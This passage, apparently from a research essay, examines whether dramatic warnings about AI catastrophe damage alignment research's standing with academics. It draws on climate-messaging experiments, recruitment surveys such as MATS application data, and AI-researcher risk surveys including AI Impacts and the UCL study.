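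Kotcher suggested that scientists are a harsher audience. He told Eos, in *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests*, that scientific culture puts "a lot of normative pressure" on people to avoid anything that looks like advocacy. His participants were not under that pressure, so their tolerance is weak evidence of how a hiring committee would react.

### Dire messages

The best-known evidence that frightening messages backfire comes from two small experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, then at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), they proposed that many people need to believe the world is just and orderly, and that these people doubt terrible predictions about global warming because the predictions threaten that belief.

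In one experiment, 97 Berkeley undergraduates read a news article about global warming that ended with either catastrophic consequences or possible solutions. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the ending about catastrophe increased scepticism and the ending about solutions reduced it. In the other experiment, described in Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people recruited online unscrambled sentences suggesting either that the world is fair or that it is unfair, then watched a frightening video about climate change. Those primed to think of the world as fair were afterwards more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

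With about 22 people in each group, chance could easily have produced or exaggerated the difference. Willer and Feinberg later shared this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021) called the original experiments underpowered, meaning too small to be reliable, and proposed to repeat them with 6,860 participants. They also clarified that both versions of the original message were dire and differed in whether the problem seemed solvable. The 2011 experiments are therefore stronger evidence against alarming messages that offer no solution than against alarming messages in general.

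Larger experiments since then have mostly found small effects, and the direction depends on what the researchers measured. In 2024 nearly 250 researchers published a comparison of climate messages involving 59,000 people in 63 countries. One entirely gloomy message told readers that rising seas had blinded them to threats "much closer at hand and much more catastrophic", according to the researchers' article for Resilience. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), dire messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12%. No message persuaded people to put more effort into a tedious task that paid for tree planting.

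That result may help explain why popular accounts of AI risk are so dramatic. If people pass on frightening messages more readily, the version of a worry that reaches a busy professor will often be the most frightening one, even if most writers on the subject are restrained. Popular framing would then influence academics without anyone intending it to. This is a guess, since nobody in the study read about AI.

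*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) is closer to a pure test of wording. The researchers told some of the 10,527 participants that scientists agree humans are changing the climate, and told others that scientists also agree it is a crisis. The first message corrected many people's misperceptions about how far scientists agree. Adding the statement about a crisis did not change the message's effectiveness.

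*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited ways of presenting climate change on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans to see which would lead to public, political or financial action. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that positive messages worked best.

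Evidence that fear motivates people has not held up well either. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues found that a threatening message about climate change made young adults see more risk and feel more ready to become activists. Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, with the same materials and a similar sample. Those effects did not reappear, according to the entry *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

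A single alarming text therefore seems to do little to change the average reader's beliefs about climate change in either direction. By the same reasoning, one newspaper article about killer robots probably did not turn many readers against alignment. Repeated exposure could have a larger effect than these experiments can detect. The experiments also measured belief in the danger, and an academic could believe in the danger but still think less of the person who described it luridly.

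### Radical flanks

The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's most extreme members on support for its moderates. It could be negative, if people judge the moderates by their association with the radicals, or positive, if the moderates look reasonable by comparison. People who worry about popular framings of AI risk are partly worried that radicals such as Yudkowsky reduce support for moderates such as a professor who studies how to make AI systems reliable.

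*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about one activist group, rated it, and then read about a second, moderate group whose description was the same for everyone. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, a radical agenda meant ending all use of animals for food, and radical tactics included throwing blood and entrails over delivery trucks.

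Radical tactics hurt the group that used them but helped the moderates. In the second experiment, on climate change, average support for the moderate group was 73 out of 100 when the other group had damaged property and thrown stones, and 69 when it had marched peacefully. Participants also saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more. A radical agenda did not increase support for the moderates in the animal rights experiment, though it made people identify with them somewhat more, and it had no detectable effect on how people saw the moderates in the climate experiment.

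Popular warnings about AI consist mainly of alarming claims and demands, so they seem closer to a radical agenda than to radical tactics. If so, the experiments by Simpson and colleagues suggest that the warnings neither help nor hurt moderate alignment researchers much. But this classification is debatable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. In its three experiments, extreme tactics reduced support for the cause, whereas Simpson and colleagues found no change in support for the wider aims of either movement they studied.

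Simpson and colleagues also warn that their design favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which invites comparison. If weeks had passed between the two readings, they might have remembered only that animal activists throw blood. Participants could also tell the groups apart because each had a name and a description. A professor who knows alignment only from news stories may not know it has moderates, and opponents of a movement often have an interest in blurring the difference between its moderates and its radicals.

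### How far the public can stand in for academics

Jensen and colleagues studied academics, as did the researchers who interviewed scientists about their public work, and Bowman examined what academics had written. The experiments on advocacy, dire messages and radical flanks all studied members of the public, plus some students. Together, these studies provide little evidence about how academics respond to alarming messages, because the research on academics is mostly about careers and the experiments on alarming messages didn't include them.

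Some of the results from the public probably carry over to academics, who also judge things by comparison and are unlikely to be much more affected than other people by reading one article. But academics are probably less forgiving than the participants in these experiments. A computer scientist can check a claim about AI against their own knowledge, so a technical mistake that a lay reader would miss may badly damage the writer's credibility. Many academics also have a professional interest in rejecting the warning, unlike most of the public.

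The subject of the warning also matters. The public's tolerance of climate advocacy may owe a lot to the near-unanimous agreement among climate scientists. Most participants had also heard of global warming long before they read the invented scientist's post. Someone who warns of extinction from AI, by contrast, is taking one side in an open dispute among experts.

The histories of nanotechnology and recombinant DNA also suggest that scientists and people outside their field can react differently to the same claims. Members of Congress were enthusiastic about Drexler's machines even though chemists had already dismissed them, and many biologists shunned Jonathan King after the Cambridge city council had taken his concerns seriously. Experiments that gave AI researchers different arguments to read avoid the problem of studying the wrong audience.

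## Who dramatic accounts recruit into alignment research

The first half of the claim is easier to test than the second, because people who work on AI risk can say what brought them to it. The most detailed attempt dates from autumn 2020, when Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who were doing or considering "longtermist" work. Such work aims to improve humanity's long-run future, and includes preventing pandemics as well as alignment. The foundation invited people whose careers it expected to do a great deal of good, and its staff guessed that a typical respondent spent about three hours on the questionnaire.

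### What recruits credit

Respondents described how they first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, such as the risk of human extinction, and a staff member sorted the answers. According to Open Philanthropy, the most common source was a friend, partner or relative (about 26%), and another person played at least some part in 36% of cases. Only 4% named a school or university class, and fewer still named the work of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warns that a machine much smarter than people might wipe out humanity.

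Books and essays seem to have mattered more later on. Respondents gave 867 answers when asked to list the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Open Philanthropy reports that about 38% of these named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or discussion group, while the rest were things like a supportive family. Writing made up about 15% of the specific answers, or roughly 6% of all 867. That includes the philosopher Peter Singer's work on charity and animals, so the share naming an account of AI catastrophe must be lower.

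Respondents also rated 34 possible influences from a list. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writings were among the seven that scored highly under every counting method the staff used, alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. So popular writing helped recruit people, though less often than organisations and personal contacts did.

These responses are better evidence that popular writing in general recruits researchers than that dramatic warnings do. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, which introduced some respondents to ideas about AI risk, is about how to reason well, not about AI destroying the world. *Superintelligence* does warn of extinction, but much of it is dense philosophical argument. Respondents who credit either author may therefore have been drawn in by something other than a vivid catastrophe.

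The answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. The foundation ranked first or second among influences when respondents chose from its list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. Respondents also had reasons to be polite, since Open Philanthropy knew who had given each answer and funded some of the other organisations.

Popular writers can also influence researchers indirectly. One of the blog posts that respondents named was a popular summary of ideas from Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Technical papers can pass on such ideas too. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and describes how *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their worries into five engineering problems. A student who credits *Concrete Problems* is therefore indirectly influenced by both writers,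 even without having read them.

Two other surveys are less useful here. The 2020 Effective Altruism Survey had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's, and personal contact was again the most common introduction. About 7% named a podcast and 2% a class. However, the survey covered the whole movement, including people who work on global poverty. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* lists GiveWell, which recommends charities, among the four most common influences. LessWrong and the Harry Potter story had introduced a somewhat larger share of Open Philanthropy's respondents, which suggests that they draw people into work on the long-term future in particular. In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its own users what had affected their career plans. They had all found a careers service already, so their answers are not a fair comparison of careers advice with books.

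### Young, technical and mostly new to the field

Half of Open Philanthropy's respondents had encountered the ideas by the age of 20, and 27% by 18. They were also unusually academic, with 68% having studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, 39% holding or working towards a doctorate, and 61% having attended one of the world's top 15 universities. This is partly because of whom the foundation knew and chose to invite. Only one of the classes that had introduced people to the ideas was in computer science, and the rest were in philosophy.

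Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, described a similar mixture in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said the community's members came mainly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. Academic computer scientists took part, but she did not consider the work mainstream among them. She thought some earlier sceptics became worried when they saw what ChatGPT could do. If she is right, reading a frightening book was not what changed their minds.

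More recent figures come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. About three-quarters of the applicants chose the experimental research track, sometimes along with others, and under a third chose theory. MATS also accepts applications from technical researchers who have never worked in machine learning. Most applicants are starting a research career or changing direction. The figures don't include what first interested them in AI safety.

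Popular accounts of AI risk may also recruit people to build the technology. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says that the same "doomer" writings inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Judging the benefit of dramatic warnings by the people they recruit therefore requires knowing what those people went on to do.

### Whether recent warnings raised applications

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published "AI 2027", a month-by-month scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction, and in September Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. If prominent warnings like these recruit many people, applications to training programmes should have risen afterwards. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives the following figures.

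| Cohort | Completed applications | Applicants with a bachelor's degree as highest level | Applicants at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 44% | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 38% | 24% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 36% | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 35% | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | Unreliable | Unreliable |

The education figures for summer 2026 add up to only 75%. Applicants became better qualified over the four earlier cohorts, although MATS says the opposite in its commentary.

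MATS's recorded applications for summer 2026, which closed in January, were 52% higher than a year earlier, but the increase may mostly reflect a change in counting rather than a response to the warnings. In *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, an online discussion, a MATS organiser put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. That cohort had 98 fellows, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, which implies roughly 2,300 first-stage applicants and 1,400 who finished. The table's figure for that summer therefore seems to include only people who finished. The figure for summer 2026 includes people whom MATS turned down at the first stage, so applications may not have grown at all if both years are counted the same way.

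MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, so they were not new recruits. The winter figures better support the claim that dramatic accounts recruit people, since applications rose by 48% between the winter before "AI 2027" and the winter after it. But AI systems also improved a great deal that year, and any growth in jobs and funding would have attracted applicants too.

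It is also unclear whether the 2023 statements drew people into alignment research. Transformer reported that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and most of that growth must have come before summer 2024. Those years included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as the pause letter and the extinction statement. Ahmed attributes much of the field's rise to the hundreds of millions of dollars that sympathetic donors had provided.

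It may also be too early to look for the effect of the 2025 warnings. The people in Open Philanthropy's survey typically came to its advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas. A student who read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in its first month might not apply for a competitive research fellowship until 2028.

### The readers whom these surveys miss

Suppose 1,000 computer scientists read a book about AI catastrophe. Twenty take up alignment research, 200 become more dismissive of it, and the other 780 do not change their minds. A survey of people entering the field could reach only the 20, and all of them might credit the book. The survey would give the same result whether the book had put off nobody or 900 people.

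If 12 of the 20 would have joined anyway after reading something else, the book added only eight. Some of the 200 might likewise have become dismissive without it. We also can't tell from the numbers alone whether the book did more harm than good, because one full-time researcher may matter more than the mild disdain of ten colleagues, unless one of those colleagues decides whom the department hires. To measure the harm, someone would have to survey a sample of readers, including those who never joined, and compare them with similar people who had not read the book.

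Eli Rose, who ran the Open Philanthropy survey, says it is "primarily data about success stories" and would miss anyone the ideas had completely put off. A 1995 survey of nanotechnologists would have had the same fault. It would also have counted Richard Smalley, who later became a critic of Drexler's ideas, as a success for Drexler's book.

Even some people who stayed in the field show signs of having been put off. Respondents reacted negatively more often to influences associated with the rationalists, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and LessWrong, than to the other influences on the list. Some of those same influences had also helped a lot of people. So the same writing can attract some readers and annoy others, and perhaps sometimes do both to the same reader. But a negative reaction to a rationalist organisation or forum may have nothing to do with warnings of catastrophe.

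*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the community's mistakes, they commonly said it had been too insular and had put people off with weird or extreme views. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so hostility to the cause doesn't explain the criticism. However, they were guessing about what other people thought, and nobody from MIRI, which several of them criticised, was available to reply.

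### A field with its own reading list

Recruitment could also affect alignment's reputation indirectly, by giving the field a culture that outsiders find strange. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink that the study began with the list of projects funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried before his exchange collapsed in 2022.

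Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, and follows online debates about the future of humanity. The student then takes a job building language models, reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings, and eventually notices that this community is influencing governments and the press. Ahmed and colleagues think many real careers look like this. If so, recruits read the same few books and learn from one another what counts as a good argument, often before they have much contact with academic researchers who disagree.

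The people whom dramatic accounts recruit could make those accounts less credible to academics. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, who "reinvent" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic venues. Recruits may also defend their views badly. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a piece by people who run such outreach, warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. A professor who hears about catastrophic risk from such a student will probably take it less seriously, even if the original author argued the case carefully.

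Ahmed and colleagues offer good evidence that this culture exists, but did not measure how it affects the field's standing. Ahmed is also a critic and told Overthink that many researchers regard the work as pseudoscientific and fearmongering. The direction of causation is also uncertain. According to Transformer, the field worked almost alone for close to a decade, so recruits may have built their own forums and fellowships partly because universities had no place for them.

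The community's response to the study has been modest. When somebody posted its introduction on LessWrong, a reader complained that it was hard to read and lacked a clear main point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* responds more substantially. It largely accepts the criticism and proposes that researchers publish their materials and make their claims easy for outsiders to check, so that a close-knit group is at least open to challenge. Other insiders defend the closeness as practical. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers very long in AI.

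One reader of Transformer's article on insularity thought that people in AI safety talk mostly to each other and so address the public in abstract calculations about billions of future lives, with too few human stories. This is almost the opposite of the worry about dramatic warnings, since it implies that the field's culture makes its warnings dull as well as odd.

The culture may be changing as the field grows. The MATS organiser thought the average fellow spent much more time on machine-learning experiments, and less on reading about AI safety strategy, than three years earlier. MATS had repeatedly tried to run strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows took much interest. Recruits like these have more in common with other computer scientists than the readers of *Superintelligence* did, and may be easier for a sceptical department to hire.

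## Surveys of what AI researchers believe about catastrophic risk

In October 2023, more than half of the AI researchers who answered a large survey gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In summer 2024, another team asked AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. The worry can therefore look mainstream or fringe depending on which survey is cited. Much of the difference arises because the first survey asked how likely such an outcome was, while the second asked only for each researcher's greatest worry.

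### The AI Impacts surveys

The research organisation AI Impacts has run four surveys of AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first two went to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Most of the questions have stayed the same. One asks respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

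In 2016, the median respondent gave the extremely bad outcome a 5% probability and the extremely good one 20%. Just under half wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and Critch and Krueger note that only 12% wanted it prioritized less. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited. The median probability was still 5% for the extremely bad outcome but had fallen to 10% for the extremely good one.

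The 2023 round was much larger. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected the names of everyone who had published in five leading conferences and one journal in 2022. They found 20,066 email addresses, 18,459 of them working, and offered $50 for a completed survey. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Besides the general question about long-run effects, each respondent received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

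| Question in 2023 | Number of answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, assuming machines that can do every task | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

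Some of these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the third row should not be higher than the second, but it was in both 2022 and 2023. The first row should be the highest, because respondents could also count other terrible outcomes and had to assume that extremely capable machines would exist, yet it has the lowest mean. Different people answered the three extinction questions, so chance may explain part of the gap between them, but the pattern suggests that many respondents had no settled number in mind.

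The survey's forecasts of AI progress show the same sensitivity to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about every *occupation*, the date was 2116. The researchers do not know why the answers were so far apart.

A 2023 study of the general public by the Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds after seeing examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, gives two reasons to doubt that AI researchers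 would shift so far. Somebody who thinks the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. And respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI, and so had probably considered other unlikely disasters, gave similar numbers to the rest, or slightly higher ones. Nobody seems to have tested AI researchers with the odds format and examples of rare events.

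The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. The 272 AI experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. A financial loss of $100 billion, which a bad hurricane can cause, was enough to count as catastrophic, so this finding is not directly comparable to the AI Impacts results, though it sounds far more alarming. Even in the AI Impacts surveys, "extinction" is an imprecise summary, because the questions include permanent disempowerment and some respondents mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments.

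AI Impacts had not published the results of its 2024 round by the time of the *FAQ*. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compared AI models' estimates with human researchers' and still relied on the 2023 figures. Those figures record what people thought about AI systems much weaker than today's.

### Other surveys from before 2025

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML to take a survey, and 524 (20%) took part. A strong majority favoured prioritising AI safety research. Respondents' median probability for an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2%, lower than in any AI Impacts round. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions and changed the definition of human-level AI, so the lower figure does not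 show that concern dipped in 2019 and then recovered.

In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics. They received 327 responses from a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. Of the respondents, 36% agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Michael and colleagues did not ask for a probability, so two people who both thought the chance was 3% might have answered differently if only one of them considered 3% high enough to be plausible.

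Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how other respondents had answered, and the guesses were often wrong. For example, respondents greatly overestimated how many others thought that making existing systems larger could solve practical problems. Since researchers can misjudge opinion in their own field, the impression that "most academics" dismiss catastrophic risk may also be wrong. An academic may keep quiet about a worry that many colleagues privately share.

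The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) cites two smaller studies. In a 2023 poll of 216 computer science professors, 72% were extremely or somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that included 59 experts on AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for a group of people with strong forecasting records was 0.38%.

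### The AAAI panel and the London survey

Two reports published in 2025 asked AI researchers about their field without asking for a probability of disaster. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field's main learned society, surveyed 475 people for the first, a report on the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work. When asked to choose, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

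Neither result shows how many of the 475 worried about extinction. Someone may think that later methods will lead to AGI even if current ones will not, and someone who prefers acceptable risk may hold almost any view of how large the risk is.

The second report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), came from a team at University College London, which later wrote up its findings on risk in a separate paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). According to that paper, the team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020. It invited 99,516 of them to take the survey in June 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed responses. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

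O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities because they think this treats respondents as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their uncertainty. They instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher then read the 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of about fifty categories.

Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with a published share of 3.4%. Malicious use ranked first with only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, calls the result "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk".

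The low figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. Worries about alignment and control made up another 4.0%, advanced or superintelligent AI 2.0%, and human disempowerment 1.0%. If no answer fell into more than one of these categories, the four together would come to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. That probably overcounts the people worried about catastrophe, since someone can worry about control without expecting a disaster. Merging categories would also enlarge the other worries, as nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam acknowledges that the 3% gives an incomplete picture and thinks the language of existential risk has spread beyond its original niche.

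Hype was the main worry of 5.1% of respondents, more than chose existential risk, and another 5.4% were most worried that the public misunderstands AI. One respondent complained that people either overhype AI or see it as evil "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Another, who was most worried about bad actors, added that this had nothing to do with a rogue superintelligence like the ones in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the Terminator films. These comments show that some researchers associate worry about existential risk with Hollywood and reject it. But the hype category also covers salesmen's promises, and O'Donovan and colleagues did not count how many respondents in it were complaining about predictions of doom.

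### Why both results can be true

A computer scientist might think AI is almost certain to fill elections with fake videos and has a 5% chance of eventually destroying humanity. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she would say 5%. If the London team asked what worries her most, she might well say fake videos. Her answers are consistent, because the first is an estimate of how likely one outcome is and the second is the outcome most on her mind.

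Even in the AI Impacts survey, which critics consider alarmist, researchers were more concerned about misinformation than about rogue AI. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals came about halfway down the list.

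Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a short summary of Stuart Russell's argument about alignment, which is that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, so a department whose members share these views might respect alignment research and still prefer to hire in other areas.

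How seriously to take the 5% is less clear. A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and anyone who reasoned that way would probably rank extinction as a greater concern than fake videos. Respondents may think the danger is remote or feel they can do nothing about it. They may also have written down a small number only because they had to answer, and not thought about it since. If the numbers reflect real beliefs, most researchers already accept that the risk deserves attention, but if they are offhand guesses, they show little more than an unwillingness to rule it out.

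The two surveys also sampled different groups. The London sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it, while AI Impacts invited only authors from leading AI venues. Concern also varied with expectations about AGI. Among London respondents who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

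Some results also bear on why academics are sceptical. If researchers dismissed catastrophic risk to protect their jobs, one might expect those at AI companies to worry least, but Karanam reports that the share most worried about existential risk was the same in industry and academia. Hobbhahn had found professors and postdocs the most dismissive people he spoke to, yet in the AI Impacts data seniority made little difference to the probability that people gave to extremely bad outcomes. Perhaps senior academics are only less patient in conversation. The slightly higher estimates from people who had thought more about the subject agree with the link between familiarity and concern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

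### Thomas Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every AI researcher accepts. He also thought that most respondents would answer without careful analysis, and that funders should pay for research on each risk and benefit instead of polls on how much to worry.

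Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He complained that it encouraged "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that other busy senior people would do the same, leaving a more junior sample, and pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Others were suspicious because AI Impacts had received money from funders connected with effective altruism.

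Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. The *FAQ* argues that policymakers have to bet on guesses about the future. It adds that people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. In response to concerns about funding, AI Impacts says that money for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money went to respondents to make the sample less biased.

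Dietterich is right that the general question builds in a contested assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their average answers were higher. His point about careful analysis is harder to answer, because the wording affected the results so much and because Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not expert forecasters. The survey can still show what researchers believe, even if those beliefs are poorly thought out.

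Dietterich's refusal is also a small piece of evidence about credibility. The questionnaire consists of definitions and percentages, with none of the drama of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he rejected it for its assumptions and the point of view he saw behind it. A toned-down popular warning would probably not have satisfied him either.

### How much the missing answers could matter

If many researchers who share Dietterich's view also declined, the survey would overstate concern. This error, called nonresponse bias, occurs when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. The 2023 figures set firm limits on how large this bias could be.

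Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 responded. On the general question, 37.8% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which would be about 1,050 people if all 2,778 had answered it. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 5.7% (1,050 of 18,459), if all 15,681 nonrespondents would have given less than 10%, to 90.6% (16,731 of 18,459), if they would all have given 10% or more.

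The question about losing control of AI had the highest share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance, 51.4%. AI Impacts put this question to a random subset of respondents, so the share should be the same among the rest. Without further assumptions, the survey therefore shows only that between 7.7% and 92.7% of the researchers invited would give such a disaster at least a 10% chance.

The limits are so wide because 85% of the people invited did not answer. The London survey's response rate was even lower. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% of those invited finished it, compared with 14% for AI Impacts, and the team then excluded a fifth of the finished surveys because the respondents had not ticked a consent box. The 3.4% who named existential risk are about 126 of the nearly 100,000 people invited.

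Neither extreme is at all likely. If the researchers who did not answer were half as likely as respondents to give at least 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 22% on the general question and 30% on the question about control, which are still substantial minorities. The median of 5% is less secure. On the general question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%, and the median for everyone invited would drop below 5% if fewer than 49% of non-respondents would have given at least 5%.

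AI Impacts has reasonable evidence that the bias is smaller than this. Its 2023 email invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. The opening page of the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also mentioned only a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". Most people who ignored the 2023 email therefore had little reason to expect questions about extinction. According to the *FAQ*, only about 15% of those who looked at the questions, or roughly 490 people, left without answering any. If all of them would have answered less than 10%, including them would lower the share answering 10% or more from 38% to 32%.

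People who were already worried did not drive the result either. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that alignment researchers did not dominate the survey, but weaker evidence about people who recognised Grace's name or the survey's earlier rounds and deleted the email. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to say why. Only 12 replied, and 2 of them mentioned wanting to prevent harm they expected from such research, including attention to long-term risks at the expense of present problems.

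### Whether concern changed during the warnings of 2023

The 2022 round closed in August 2022, and the 2023 round opened in October 2023. The pause letter, the extinction statement, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all came out between the two rounds. If the warnings had turned researchers against the idea of catastrophic risk, their answers might have changed from one round to the next.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
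|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of an extremely bad long-run effect | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving that effect at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Mean probability that AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean probability that inability to control AI causes it | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Share wanting AI safety research to have more priority | 68% | 70% |
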